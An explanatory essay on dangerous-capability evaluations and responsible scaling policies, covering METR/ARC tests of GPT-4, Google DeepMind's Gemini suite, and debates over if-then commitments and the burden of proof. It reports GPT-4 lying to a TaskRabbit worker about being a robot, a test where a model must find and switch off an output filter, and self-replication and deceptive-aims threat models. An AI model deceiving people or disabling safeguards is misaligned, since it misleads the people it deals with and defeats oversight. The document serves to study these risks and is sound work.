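# Dangerous-capability evaluations as evidence about catastrophic AI risk

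## What the evaluations are and what they were meant to answer

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or running and copying itself without human help. Most of the models tested are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge bodies of text and often turn out to have abilities their developers did not plan. Developers test their own models, and outside groups and government institutes also test some of them. The practice took shape in 2022 and 2023, during a dispute over whether there was any good reason to expect a catastrophe from AI.

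### The older argument and the charge of speculation

The older case for catastrophic risk rested mostly on reasoning about systems that did not yet exist. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets it out in six premises: (1) by 2070 it will be possible to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks like research, strategy and persuasion, and that plan with an accurate picture of what power would get them; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to release; (4) some released systems will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity permanently loses control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The argument relies heavily on the idea that power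 helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner with a faulty objective has a reason to acquire power and to resist whoever tries to take it away. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough subjective probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about 5% overall. By May 2022 his estimate was above 10%.

Critics objected that none of this was evidence. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, suspected that even most people who worried about runaway AI thought it would take an unforeseeable scientific advance. If so, they argued, the harms of existing systems should come first, because people can study and control those systems now.

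Some people who took the risk seriously agreed that the evidence for it was limited. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems meet objectives as literally specified while missing their purpose, but no public example of a system seeking power against its designers' wishes. She concluded that arguments about future systems therefore "remain somewhat speculative", though she also thought the risk impossible to dismiss. She interviewed six researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk, and several told her that observed behavior was only a small part of why they were concerned. Skeptics who did not accept the conceptual argument had little else to examine.

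### Capability and propensity

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes two kinds of evaluation for judging whether a model is dangerous. Dangerous-capability evaluations test a model's capability, which is what it can do when someone pushes it to its best, and alignment evaluations test its propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to itself. The paper was published in May 2023 by 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a handful of nonprofits.

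Shevlane and colleagues then offered a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims turn out to be harmful. Their examples of extreme harm included tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This assumption lets testers check whether today's system can, for example, find a security hole without first settling what goals a future system will have, which was the hardest part of the older argument. They expected alignment evaluations to be much harder to build, since a model might behave well in every setting the testers thought of but badly in one they didn't.

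Their list of dangerous capabilities, which they did not consider complete, had nine entries.

| Capability | What a model with it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Find and exploit security flaws, and evade detection once inside a network |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods and keep them consistent; impersonate a person |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs, or talk them into acts they would otherwise refuse |
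| Political strategy | Plan how an actor could gain influence among many rivals |
| Weapons acquisition | Help build new weapons or gain access to existing ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out plans of many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or greatly speed up people who do |
| Situational awareness | Distinguish training, testing and real use, and behave differently in each |
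| Self-proliferation | Escape its environment, earn money, rent computers and run copies of itself |

Some of the listed capabilities are dangerous mainly because people could misuse them, while others, especially situational awareness, would matter most if a system were evading human oversight. Shevlane and colleagues thought the riskiest scenarios would combine several capabilities.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed using the results to make decisions throughout a model's development and use. Before a large training run, developers would test smaller models to forecast what the large one could do, and they would test again at regular intervals during the run. If a result was worrying, they could change the training method, train a weaker model, or delay or pause the run. Before release, the results would help them decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions.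 They would then release it in stages, with further tests after any large update, because users find applications that nobody foresaw. The paper also said that even a model used only inside the company might need testing first, and that a dangerous one would need much stronger protection against theft.

### From a threat to a score

Testers begin with a threat model, an account of how a catastrophe might happen, and work backwards to an experiment. Beth Barnes, founder of the testing organization METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), described the process in an interview with Filan (2024), *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. Her team first asks what the model would have to do in that scenario. An AI system surviving on its own, for example, would have to find computers big enough to run on. The team then turns such an activity into a task that it can code and repeat. Because testers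 can't let a model commit real crimes, they use a proxy, a legal and affordable task that is less realistic. The most faithful proxy might be a project that takes several weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars to run, so testers also build a larger number of short, cheap tasks to make the result depend less on luck.

Testers next try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model that is able to do a task may still fail because it refuses, lacks a tool, or hits a bug in the test. Testers therefore rewrite prompts, supply tools such as a web browser, and fix accidental failures on practice tasks before running the real ones. Sometimes they also fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of similar work. Barnes told Filan that the field still had no systematic way to rule out that an untried technique would raise the score. For this reason, METR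 (2024) suggested adding a safety margin to the measured result. The developer, or a thief who had stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), might also improve the model before the next round of tests.

Testers then score the attempts, usually by success rate, and compare the score with a threshold, which is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards. Barnes gave an example from AI research, which is whether the model can make running AI systems as much more efficient as a top engineer could in a day. Such levels are hard to set. For example, an engineer from Anthropic who tried one of these tasks scored zero after spending the whole time on an ambitious idea that did not work. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back. Companies began writing these promises,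 known as if-then commitments, into their policies in 2023.

OpenAI's test of GPT-4o followed this path with a harmless task. The threat was a model that copies itself onto outside computers and gathers resources there. This would require, among other things, setting up a language model on a rented server, which is routine work for a programmer. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the testers gave GPT-4o access to a Microsoft Azure cloud account and asked it to load a freely available language model there and make it accept requests from other programs. They supplied the tools and also set simpler versions that came with hints or covered only one part of the job. GPT-4o scored 0% on the replication tasks across 100 trials. It often completed single steps, such as creating login keys or connecting to a server. A few attempts passed the automatic grader, but the testers checked these by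 hand and found that the model had not done the job. In one case it had started a web server but ignored the requirement that a language model produce the answers. Zero is below any reasonable threshold, so this result called for no new safeguards.

### Question sets, agent tasks, uplift studies and red-teaming

The server exercise is an agent task, in which the model works inside a program that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. In a question set, the model answers a fixed list of questions, on laboratory methods for instance, and a grader checks the answers against a key. Question sets are much cheaper than agent tasks and quick to repeat on every new model, but a good score is hard to interpret. Barnes pointed out that medical and legal exams predict fairly well how good a human practitioner will be, but predict much less about a model.

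Uplift studies compare two groups to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. In a talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024), Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind described an OpenAI study in which two groups planned a biological attack, one of them with a language model. Expert judges rated the plans from the group with the model slightly higher. The comparison group is essential because a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found provides no uplift, however alarming its answers look.

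Expert red-teaming is the least standardized of these formats, because specialists act as attackers and probe the model however they see fit. Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to examine GPT-4, in fields ranging from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they got useful information from it about equipment and suppliers for weapons, but its longer technical answers were often vague or wrong, and they could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. One expert connected GPT-4 to a set of chemistry tools and had it find a purchasable alternative to a leukemia drug. The exercise was benign, but someone could repeat it with a dangerous compound. OpenAI acknowledged that its experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that this shaped what they looked for. Red-teaming of this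 sort produces unexpected findings, but no score that can be compared with a threshold or with an earlier model's results.

### The first tests of GPT-4

One group of these red-teamers, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked more specifically whether GPT-4 could gain resources and copy itself without human help. ARC was a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. OpenAI called this risk "speculative" in the same document that reported the results. ARC placed the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. The team tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. Tasks included phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, hiding traces of activity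 and hiring people online for small jobs.

ARC found that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself. In *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), Barnes wrote that current systems were not capable enough to pose very large risks, but that this could change quickly. OpenAI acknowledged that the evidence was weak. ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model and had no access to the final version, which had a longer context window and solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment would require both fine-tuning and testing the final version.

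The public remembered the part of the exercise in which GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring someone, though many retellings made it sound as if the model had thought up the whole scheme. The episode is evidence of some skill at deception, because the model produced a serviceable lie when a task called for one, but it is very little evidence of independent planning.

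Later in 2023 the same team published a fuller version of the work, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It tested four agents on twelve tasks, some as innocuous as collecting BBC headlines or counting the dogs in a picture. The team overrode the models' refusals because it wanted to measure ability, not willingness. The agents finished only the easiest tasks, but the released version of GPT-4 completed three more than the early version, which bore out OpenAI's warning about testing an unfinished model. Newer systems have gone further. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), Pan and colleagues found in work from 2024 and 2025 that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could replicate themselves.

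### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

ARC had tested for one threat. In 2024 Phuong and her colleagues at Google DeepMind built a broader suite for the company's Gemini models, with four main classes of test. They tested hacking with capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that security enthusiasts solve for practice and fun. In the persuasion tests, a model talked to human participants and tried to win their trust, maintain a set of lies or argue them into acting against their own interest. The self-proliferation tests checked whether a model could open an email account, set up a Bitcoin address or build a product that people would pay for. The self-reasoning tests covered a model's ability to work out facts about its own situation. In one, the model had to write an angry email containing a swear word while a filter blocked all swear words in its output. It could succeed only by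 realizing that the filter existed and switching it off.

Phuong reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came only two or three months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, scored about 20% higher on most tests and 10% higher on some of the persuasion measures. A few weeks of deliberate elicitation added roughly another 30%, so a tester who skipped that step would have badly underestimated the model. Phuong also said the tests were "definitely not at the threshold", and the company still lacked very difficult hacking tests. A model could do well on the existing tests before it was dangerous enough to justify drastic action, so a high score would show progress toward that point but not that the model had reached it.

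To see how far away that point was, the team tried to measure partial success by counting the bits of help a model needed to finish a task. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so a person who picks the best of eight suggestions supplies at most three bits. If each generation of models needs less help, researchers can plot the decline and estimate when models will need none. The team also asked superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, when leading models would reach the company's critical levels. For some of those levels, the forecasters answered 2025 or 2027.

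### Who runs the tests now

The field was small at first. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and classified nine of them under safety evaluations. The count excludes unpublished work. Developers still do much of the testing. Shevlane and colleagues had argued that nothing could replace testing by developers, because a company's own staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it.

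Outsiders now test many of the leading models as well. Britain and the United States have government institutes that do this, and there are also independent groups such as METR. METR (2025) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and measured the capabilities of other models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. In 2026 it examined Claude Opus 5.5 before release. That August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, for work that now covers capability tests, the systems companies use to monitor their models, and the investigation of incidents.

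## The case for evaluations as common ground

METR's September 2023 post *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* proposes a use for these tests that people could support without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. METR had been advising companies on responsible scaling policies, a new kind of safety policy in which a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to release its models or keep making them more capable. Anthropic had published the first one shortly before.

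METR wrote that these policies should appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry and that companies need to build more advanced systems to understand the threat. Development continues unless the tests find dangerous capabilities, in which case it stops until the protections are adequate. METR added the condition "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!", and much of the later dispute has been about whether the tests can be accurate enough and who should bear the risk if they can't.

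### What a policy has to contain

METR listed five components of a good RSP:

- **Limits:** the specific test results that would show that further scaling is unsafe, or might well be.
- **Protections:** the safeguards that the company needs in order to contain the risk up to those limits.
- **Evaluation:** the procedure for catching early warning signs promptly.
- **Response:** what the company will do if a model passes a limit and the protections can't improve quickly, including whether it is prepared to pause.
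- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that the company keeps its promises, criticize the policy, and see that nobody changes it in a rushed or opaque way.

Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist in detail through the laboratory protocols for making a biological weapon. The company would need to prevent any user, inside or outside the company, from getting this help, and prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights and removing the restrictions. If it could not control what users got from the model, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and stop developing models with such capabilities until its security improved. METR expected the same capabilities to be useful in medical research, so a company with both protections could keep offering the model.

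METR's other example was a system that gathers resources and copies itself, a threat it had tested for in GPT-4. It thought such a system might spread like a computer worm, grow to millions of copies and be impractical to shut down. A company whose model could do this would need security good enough to stop the model from stealing its own weights. For capabilities that could cause human extinction, METR suggested that a policy might commit the company to pause indefinitely, because nobody could predict how long the necessary science would take.

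An escape clause also let a developer continue past its limits if it believed that its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

### Agreement without a forecast

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023 but had second thoughts by 2026, explained its political appeal in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He used the broader term "if-then commitment" for a commitment that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not ready. He wrote that people can adopt one without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent, which he called "a polarized topic". They only need to agree that certain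 situations would call for certain safeguards if they arose.

His main example also concerned chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is that a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He meant someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. The "then" is that the company may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting this advice, and must store it so that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A company that can't do this should not deploy the model or even keep a copy.

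Karnofsky called such a commitment "an appealing compromise". People who think the capability could emerge at any moment can expect important safeguards soon, while those who think it is very far off, or will never come, can expect the commitment to require little more than running some tests.

He also saw practical benefits. The people who design tests would know what they are trying to detect, and a company could plan its hiring around when it expects to reach the threshold. Anthropic had said that several of its teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of finishing the safeguards for its next level in time. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, described the policies as conditional red lines that give companies a roadmap for keeping safety and security in step with capabilities. According to the *International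 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if-then commitments are now a key part of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish.

The advocates also answered the charge of speculation. In 2024 many academics, executives and politicians were calling for "evidence-based" AI policy, often as an objection to SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies write their own safety commitments and follow them. A writer at Transformer, a publication on AI policy, replied that if-then commitments are evidence-based, because no restrictions apply until a test provides a reason for them. Until then a company only has to make a plan and test its models regularly. The writer challenged those asking for evidence to name the results that would justify action, and suspected that those who refused simply wanted to prevent regulation.

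*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposed something similar for governments. Its 25 authors, who included some of the field's most prominent researchers, acknowledged that there was no consensus about exactly how extreme risks would arise or how to manage them. They wanted requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. They thought such rules could be politically feasible even while people disagree about how fast AI will advance.

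### How accurate the tests have to be

An if-then commitment is worth making if the safeguards prevent more damage than they cost. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, used this principle to choose thresholds, counting delays to beneficial uses of AI as part of the cost. He looked for threats with some real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

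The following calculation is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, L the loss if it does and nobody adds safeguards, C the cost of the safeguards, and e the cost of the test. The test has a false-alarm rate a, which is how often it finds the capability in a model that lacks it, and a miss rate b, which is how often it fails to find a capability that is there. Compared with releasing the model with no test and no safeguards, the gain from an if-then commitment is

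p(1 − b)(L − C) − (1 − p)aC − e

The term containing L is the benefit of catching a real danger, since the safeguards cost C and prevent L. From this we subtract the cost of safeguards triggered by a false alarm and the cost of the test. Suppose L is 100, C is 10 and e is 0.1, and that one person thinks there is a 60% chance that the capability is present while a skeptic thinks there is a 2% chance.

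| Policy | Gain for the worried person (p = 0.6) | Gain for the skeptic (p = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Test with 5% false alarms, 10% misses | 48.3 | 1.0 |
| Test with 30% false alarms, 10% misses | 47.3 | −1.4 |
| Test with 5% false alarms, 50% misses | 26.7 | 0.3 |
| Test with 20% false alarms, 2% misses | 52.0 | −0.3 |
| Safeguards at once, with no test | 50.0 | −8.0 |

With 5% false alarms and 10% misses, both people gain from the commitment, even though one of them thinks the danger is thirty times as likely as the other does. This is the agreement that METR and Karnofsky hoped for. If false alarms rise to 30%, the worried person's gain barely changes, but the skeptic loses, because the skeptic expects almost every alarm to be false. With these numbers, the skeptic stops gaining once the false-alarm rate reaches about 15%.

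The worried person would rather add safeguards immediately, which is worth 50 to them, than wait for a test that misses one danger in ten, which is worth 48.3. They would still prefer the commitment to doing nothing, but it would be their first choice only if the miss rate fell below about 7%.

Testers can reduce misses by triggering the safeguards earlier, when a model seems to be approaching the dangerous level. Karnofsky recommended such a buffer in his Carnegie Endowment primer. But earlier alarms are more likely to be false. In the table, a test with 2% misses and 20% false alarms satisfies the worried person but not the skeptic. METR wrote in its 2023 post that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

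The bigger the possible loss, the harder it is to satisfy the worried person. If L is 10,000 because the catastrophe would be extinction, this person would prefer safeguards without a test unless the miss rate is below about 0.06%. Bengio and colleagues thought the tests of their time could sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but could not reliably rule one out, so they called for large safety margins. Karnofsky conceded in the primer that people who see the risks as huge and imminent would probably never find the framework conservative enough.

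Even a good set of tests may detect a dangerous capability late. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay by placing all dangers on a single scale of severity. The tests detect each level of danger at some rate, called the test sensitivity, and the testers report the highest level detected. An AI model can't pass a test for something it can't do, so the reported level is always at or below the true level. The probability that the tests have detected a model crossing the threshold is 1 − exp(−A), where A is the test sensitivity summed over every level between the threshold and the model's true level.

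When a model has just reached the threshold, A and the chance of detection are both zero. A grows as models move further past the threshold, and the miss rate falls to 10% when A reaches about 2.3. Reaching that value can take a long time if testers have few tests for the levels just above the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommended building some tests close to the current level of AI and others for much more severe dangers, and warned that competition between companies could leave too little money for either. Their analysis leaves out false alarms, so it addresses only the worried person's problem, not the skeptic's.

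The calculation in the table also assumes that the safeguards exist, that they work, and that the company will keep its promise. Critics of RSPs disputed all three assumptions.

### Who has to prove what

Many of the people most worried about AI rejected the compromise. In the policy paper *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) objected that RSPs presume AI to be safe, letting a company continue until its auditors have clear evidence that a model already has dangerous capabilities. They considered this self-defeating for extinction risks, where it makes no sense to intervene only after the danger arrives. They pointed out that other high-risk industries expect a company to provide evidence of safety first. *Affirmative safety* (2024) makes the same comparison, noting that where risk management is mature, developers and manufacturers must show that their activities keep risks below an acceptable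 level.

Miotti wanted governments to demand this kind of evidence before anyone trained a system using more than a certain amount of computing power. He wanted still larger training runs banned everywhere except in one international institution. He also objected that nobody could force a company to keep a voluntary promise, and that METR's escape clause let each company decide when a competitor was irresponsible enough to justify breaking its promise. The safeguards for the most capable systems did not exist, and Anthropic had acknowledged that it did not yet know what they would be. Without those safeguards, the only protection is to stop, so the cost C in the calculation becomes the cost of stopping for as long as the research takes, which could be far more than 10.

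Campos (2023), in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, compared METR's five components with ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk. Under the standard, an organization first decides how much risk it is willing to take and how it will measure likelihood and severity. METR's limits are test results, and METR did not say how likely a catastrophe would be if a model stayed below them. By contrast, Campos noted, the US nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to keep core damage to a theoretical frequency of one in 10,000 years. He argued that in risk management, not knowing the risk counts as a failure, so a company that understands its system poorly should find it harder to claim the system is safe.

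Campos would have kept the capability tests, but used them to monitor risks that the company had already identified and estimated. He proposed that a group of forecasters and risk experts estimate, for example, the annual chance that China or Russia would steal a model that Anthropic's policy permitted. He also wanted companies to call their policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", because he thought "responsible scaling" misled policymakers. The comparison is fair, although the one-in-10,000 figure comes from an industry that understands its machines much better than AI companies understand theirs. An expert panel's estimates for AI would have been very rough, but they would at least have made the companies state how much risk they were asking everyone else to accept.

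Critics also disputed the word "compromise". Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, had called RSPs "a robustly good compromise" with people who disagreed with him. The people he listed were all less worried than he was. Some thought the risks far-fetched, some expected researchers to solve the problems in time, and some cared more about the United States staying ahead. One reader complained that calling something a compromise was meaningless if it ignored everyone who disagreed from the other direction. Karnofsky answered that, as things stood, a compromise with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress.

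*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contrasts Miotti's position with that of the researcher Luca Righetti. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger before they do anything as drastic as pausing development, so he wants tests that would convince them, such as a randomized trial with people who have no expertise. They could both be right, since Righetti is concerned with what will persuade governments and Miotti with what governments ought to require.

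### Evidence as a reason to wait

If restrictions have to wait for evidence, their opponents can delay them by repeatedly asking for more. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that calls for evidence-based policy could have this effect. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

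Casper and colleagues printed a passage from that letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, removed the identifying words, and asked readers to guess which was which. They also quoted S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay action on smoking and later regretted it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". These parallels show only that industries have used the argument dishonestly before. Casper and colleagues cautioned that the people calling for evidence-based AI policy are a diverse group who do not always agree.

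Casper and colleagues' argument is stronger where they distinguish between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accepted that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but drew the opposite conclusion about process rules because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They listed 15 things that governments could do without waiting, including requiring companies to register their models, assess the risks, bring in independent assessors and report serious incidents. The downside is that some companies might have to do unnecessary paperwork.

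On this view, governments could require the testing in an if-then commitment right away and make only the expensive safeguards depend on the results. This fits the numbers in the illustration, where a test costs 0.1 and safeguards cost 10. Compulsory testing would also deal with a weakness of voluntary testing, since a company may prefer not to know what the tests would find. Casper and colleagues cited legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

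A later proposal was that companies should act as if they had made if-then commitments in 2020. People writing such commitments then might well have promised to pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or come close, and no pause followed. We can't know what anyone would have promised in 2020, and a researcher might reasonably say that a lie told in a contrived experiment is not what people were afraid of. Still, that reply is an example of the problem, since it is easy to find reasons why a threshold doesn't count once a model has reached it.

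### How the advocates replied

Several of the advocates shared their critics' fears. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies developed sufficiently advanced systems soon and on roughly their current path. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. But he worried that a campaign for a pause might lead governments to ban large training runs while researchers kept improving algorithms and manufacturers kept building chips. When the ban ended, AI could advance much faster than it would have otherwise. He thought many more people could agree to a pause that would begin only under certain conditions. Once they had accepted that a pause might be necessary, they could revise the conditions later.

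Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, appealed more directly to people who wanted a pause. He argued that they presumably had some idea of when the pause should end, so they should ask companies to put that condition into an RSP. Companies and governments don't know how to respond to a vague call for a pause, but they can adopt a specific policy. Companies are also more willing to give up possible future profits than present ones, so they will more readily accept strict rules for models that don't exist yet. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous need not object, because if they are right, the rules will never restrict anything.

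Hubinger admitted that part of the plan was missing. While models are fairly weak, capability tests can show that they would be unable to take over even if they tried. For stronger models, a company would have to understand the system well enough to be sure it wasn't hiding its real aims, and nobody knew how to do this. Hubinger wanted companies to admit this openly in their RSPs, leave a gap for the missing test, and commit not to scale further until researchers had filled it. A critic commented on the post that existing policies were much vaguer and, for the most dangerous systems, mostly relied on the public trusting the company to work something out. Hubinger agreed that companies might fail to follow through, and said he had written the post partly to encourage more scrutiny and pressure.

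Both men disclosed ties to the industry. Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties are a good reason to be careful with their claims about what was politically realistic, since the option they called realistic also allowed the companies to continue.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the thinking behind RSPs, conceded more. In *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that voluntary policies could not replace regulation and that an enforced global pause, including on computer hardware, would reduce the risk further. He thought very good RSPs could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, mainly because he expected clear signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe, but he did not derive the figure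 from data. He also said people could reasonably object to the word "responsible" if private companies were still causing a 1% risk of extinction. But he expected RSPs to make regulation easier by giving lawmakers existing practices to build on, and said he would have had serious reservations if he had expected the opposite.

METR revised parts of its post on October 26, 2023, a month after publishing it. The original described RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground". In the revised version, METR instead used the phrase "broad appeal" and stated that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks and that RSPs were no substitute for regulation. In a footnote, METR explained that some readers had feared the post would seem to present RSPs as a substitute for regulation, or as a good alternative to an immediate pause if the world could reliably achieve one. METR did not change the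 five components or the basic logic.

Bengio and colleagues supported if-then commitments as a temporary measure until regulation was complete, but they also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system keeps risks within acceptable limits. Companies already do this in aviation and for medical devices. Bengio and colleagues thought that people who disagree about the future of AI could accept this requirement, because it is easier to show that a system is safe when its capabilities are limited.

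For a weak model, then, it may not matter much who has the burden of proof. The developer can run the dangerous-capability tests, show that the model fails them by a wide margin, and use this as its safety case. The two approaches differ once a model begins to pass. Karnofsky suggested preparing for this with "limit evals", the hardest practical tests, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If a model did well even on these, no further test could settle whether it was dangerous, and he thought companies should then assume a strong possibility that it was and add the costly safeguards. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer once a model did well on the limit evals, whereas Miotti wanted the developer to have it before anyone trained the model.

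## The objection that the tests do not measure danger

If-then commitments need tests that rarely miss a dangerous capability and rarely raise a false alarm. Both error rates are hard to estimate for real tests because a score is several steps removed from actual harm. Some critics argue that the tests can miss dangerous models, and others that they can flag harmless ones. Researchers who borrow methods from the social sciences also doubt that anyone has established what the scores measure.

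### What a failed test can prove

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests of a model's behavior can set a lower bound on its capabilities but never an upper one. A model that exploits a security flaw in a test can do at least that much, but if it fails, the testers may not have found the right way to get the ability out of it. Barnett and Thiergart, like Barnes, saw no principled way to tell when testers have tried enough.

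Results on CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark, show how large the error can be. The benchmark includes buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write more data into a program's memory than the program has set aside for it. According to Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of them. Researchers at Google's Project Naptime then built better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. With it, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti 2024) reports a rise from 2% to 71%, but the 2% comes from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that comparison combines the effects of better scaffolding and a better model.

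Evaluators can respond by working harder on elicitation and by adding a safety margin to the result, as METR recommended. But the margin would have to be enormous to cover a jump from 5% to 71%. How much these measures help also depends on the threat. When the worry is misuse, testers only have to get more out of the model than an attacker could. They can do this if the developer gives them things attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it on dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart thought testers could probably outdo amateurs this way but might not match a government with large resources. Testers also lose this advantage if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them.

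When the worry is a model acting on its own, it isn't enough for testers to draw out more of its abilities than human attackers could, because the model might use abilities that no tester found. Fine-tuning can draw out a skill only if people have examples to train on, so it works for exploiting known types of security flaw but not for a type that no human has discovered.

In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart listed what a developer has to assume when it presents failed tests as proof that an existing model is safe:

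- The testers have thought of every way in which the model could cause serious harm.
- Any model that could do the dangerous task could also do the proxy task. Otherwise a model might reach the same end by another route, fail the proxy and still be dangerous.
- The testers have drawn out the model's abilities fully enough for the threat in question.

They thought a developer might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse with a lot of work, but they did not see how a developer could justify them for models acting on their own.

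Developers also use tests to decide whether it is safe to train the next model. They look for precursor capabilities, simpler skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart counted seven assumptions behind this practice.

| Assumption about future models | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Testers have considered every threat the next models could pose | A new model has abilities that nobody expected |
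| The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursors | A model has the precursor but fails the task chosen to detect it |
| The dangerous capability can't appear without the precursor | A model acquires it some other way |
| Testers draw out the precursors fully | An untried technique would have revealed them |
| The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough to act in | One underlying improvement produces both at once |
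| Developers track everything that makes models more capable | Better data or algorithms raise capability without more computing power |
| Forecasts based on the results are accurate | Forecasters have no track record, and few generations of models may remain in which to build one |

Barnett and Thiergart considered the sixth assumption feasible if developers report honestly, but thought nobody could yet justify most of the others. They wanted regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, have outside experts review the defense, and halt development if the defense was inadequate. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Miotti had proposed.

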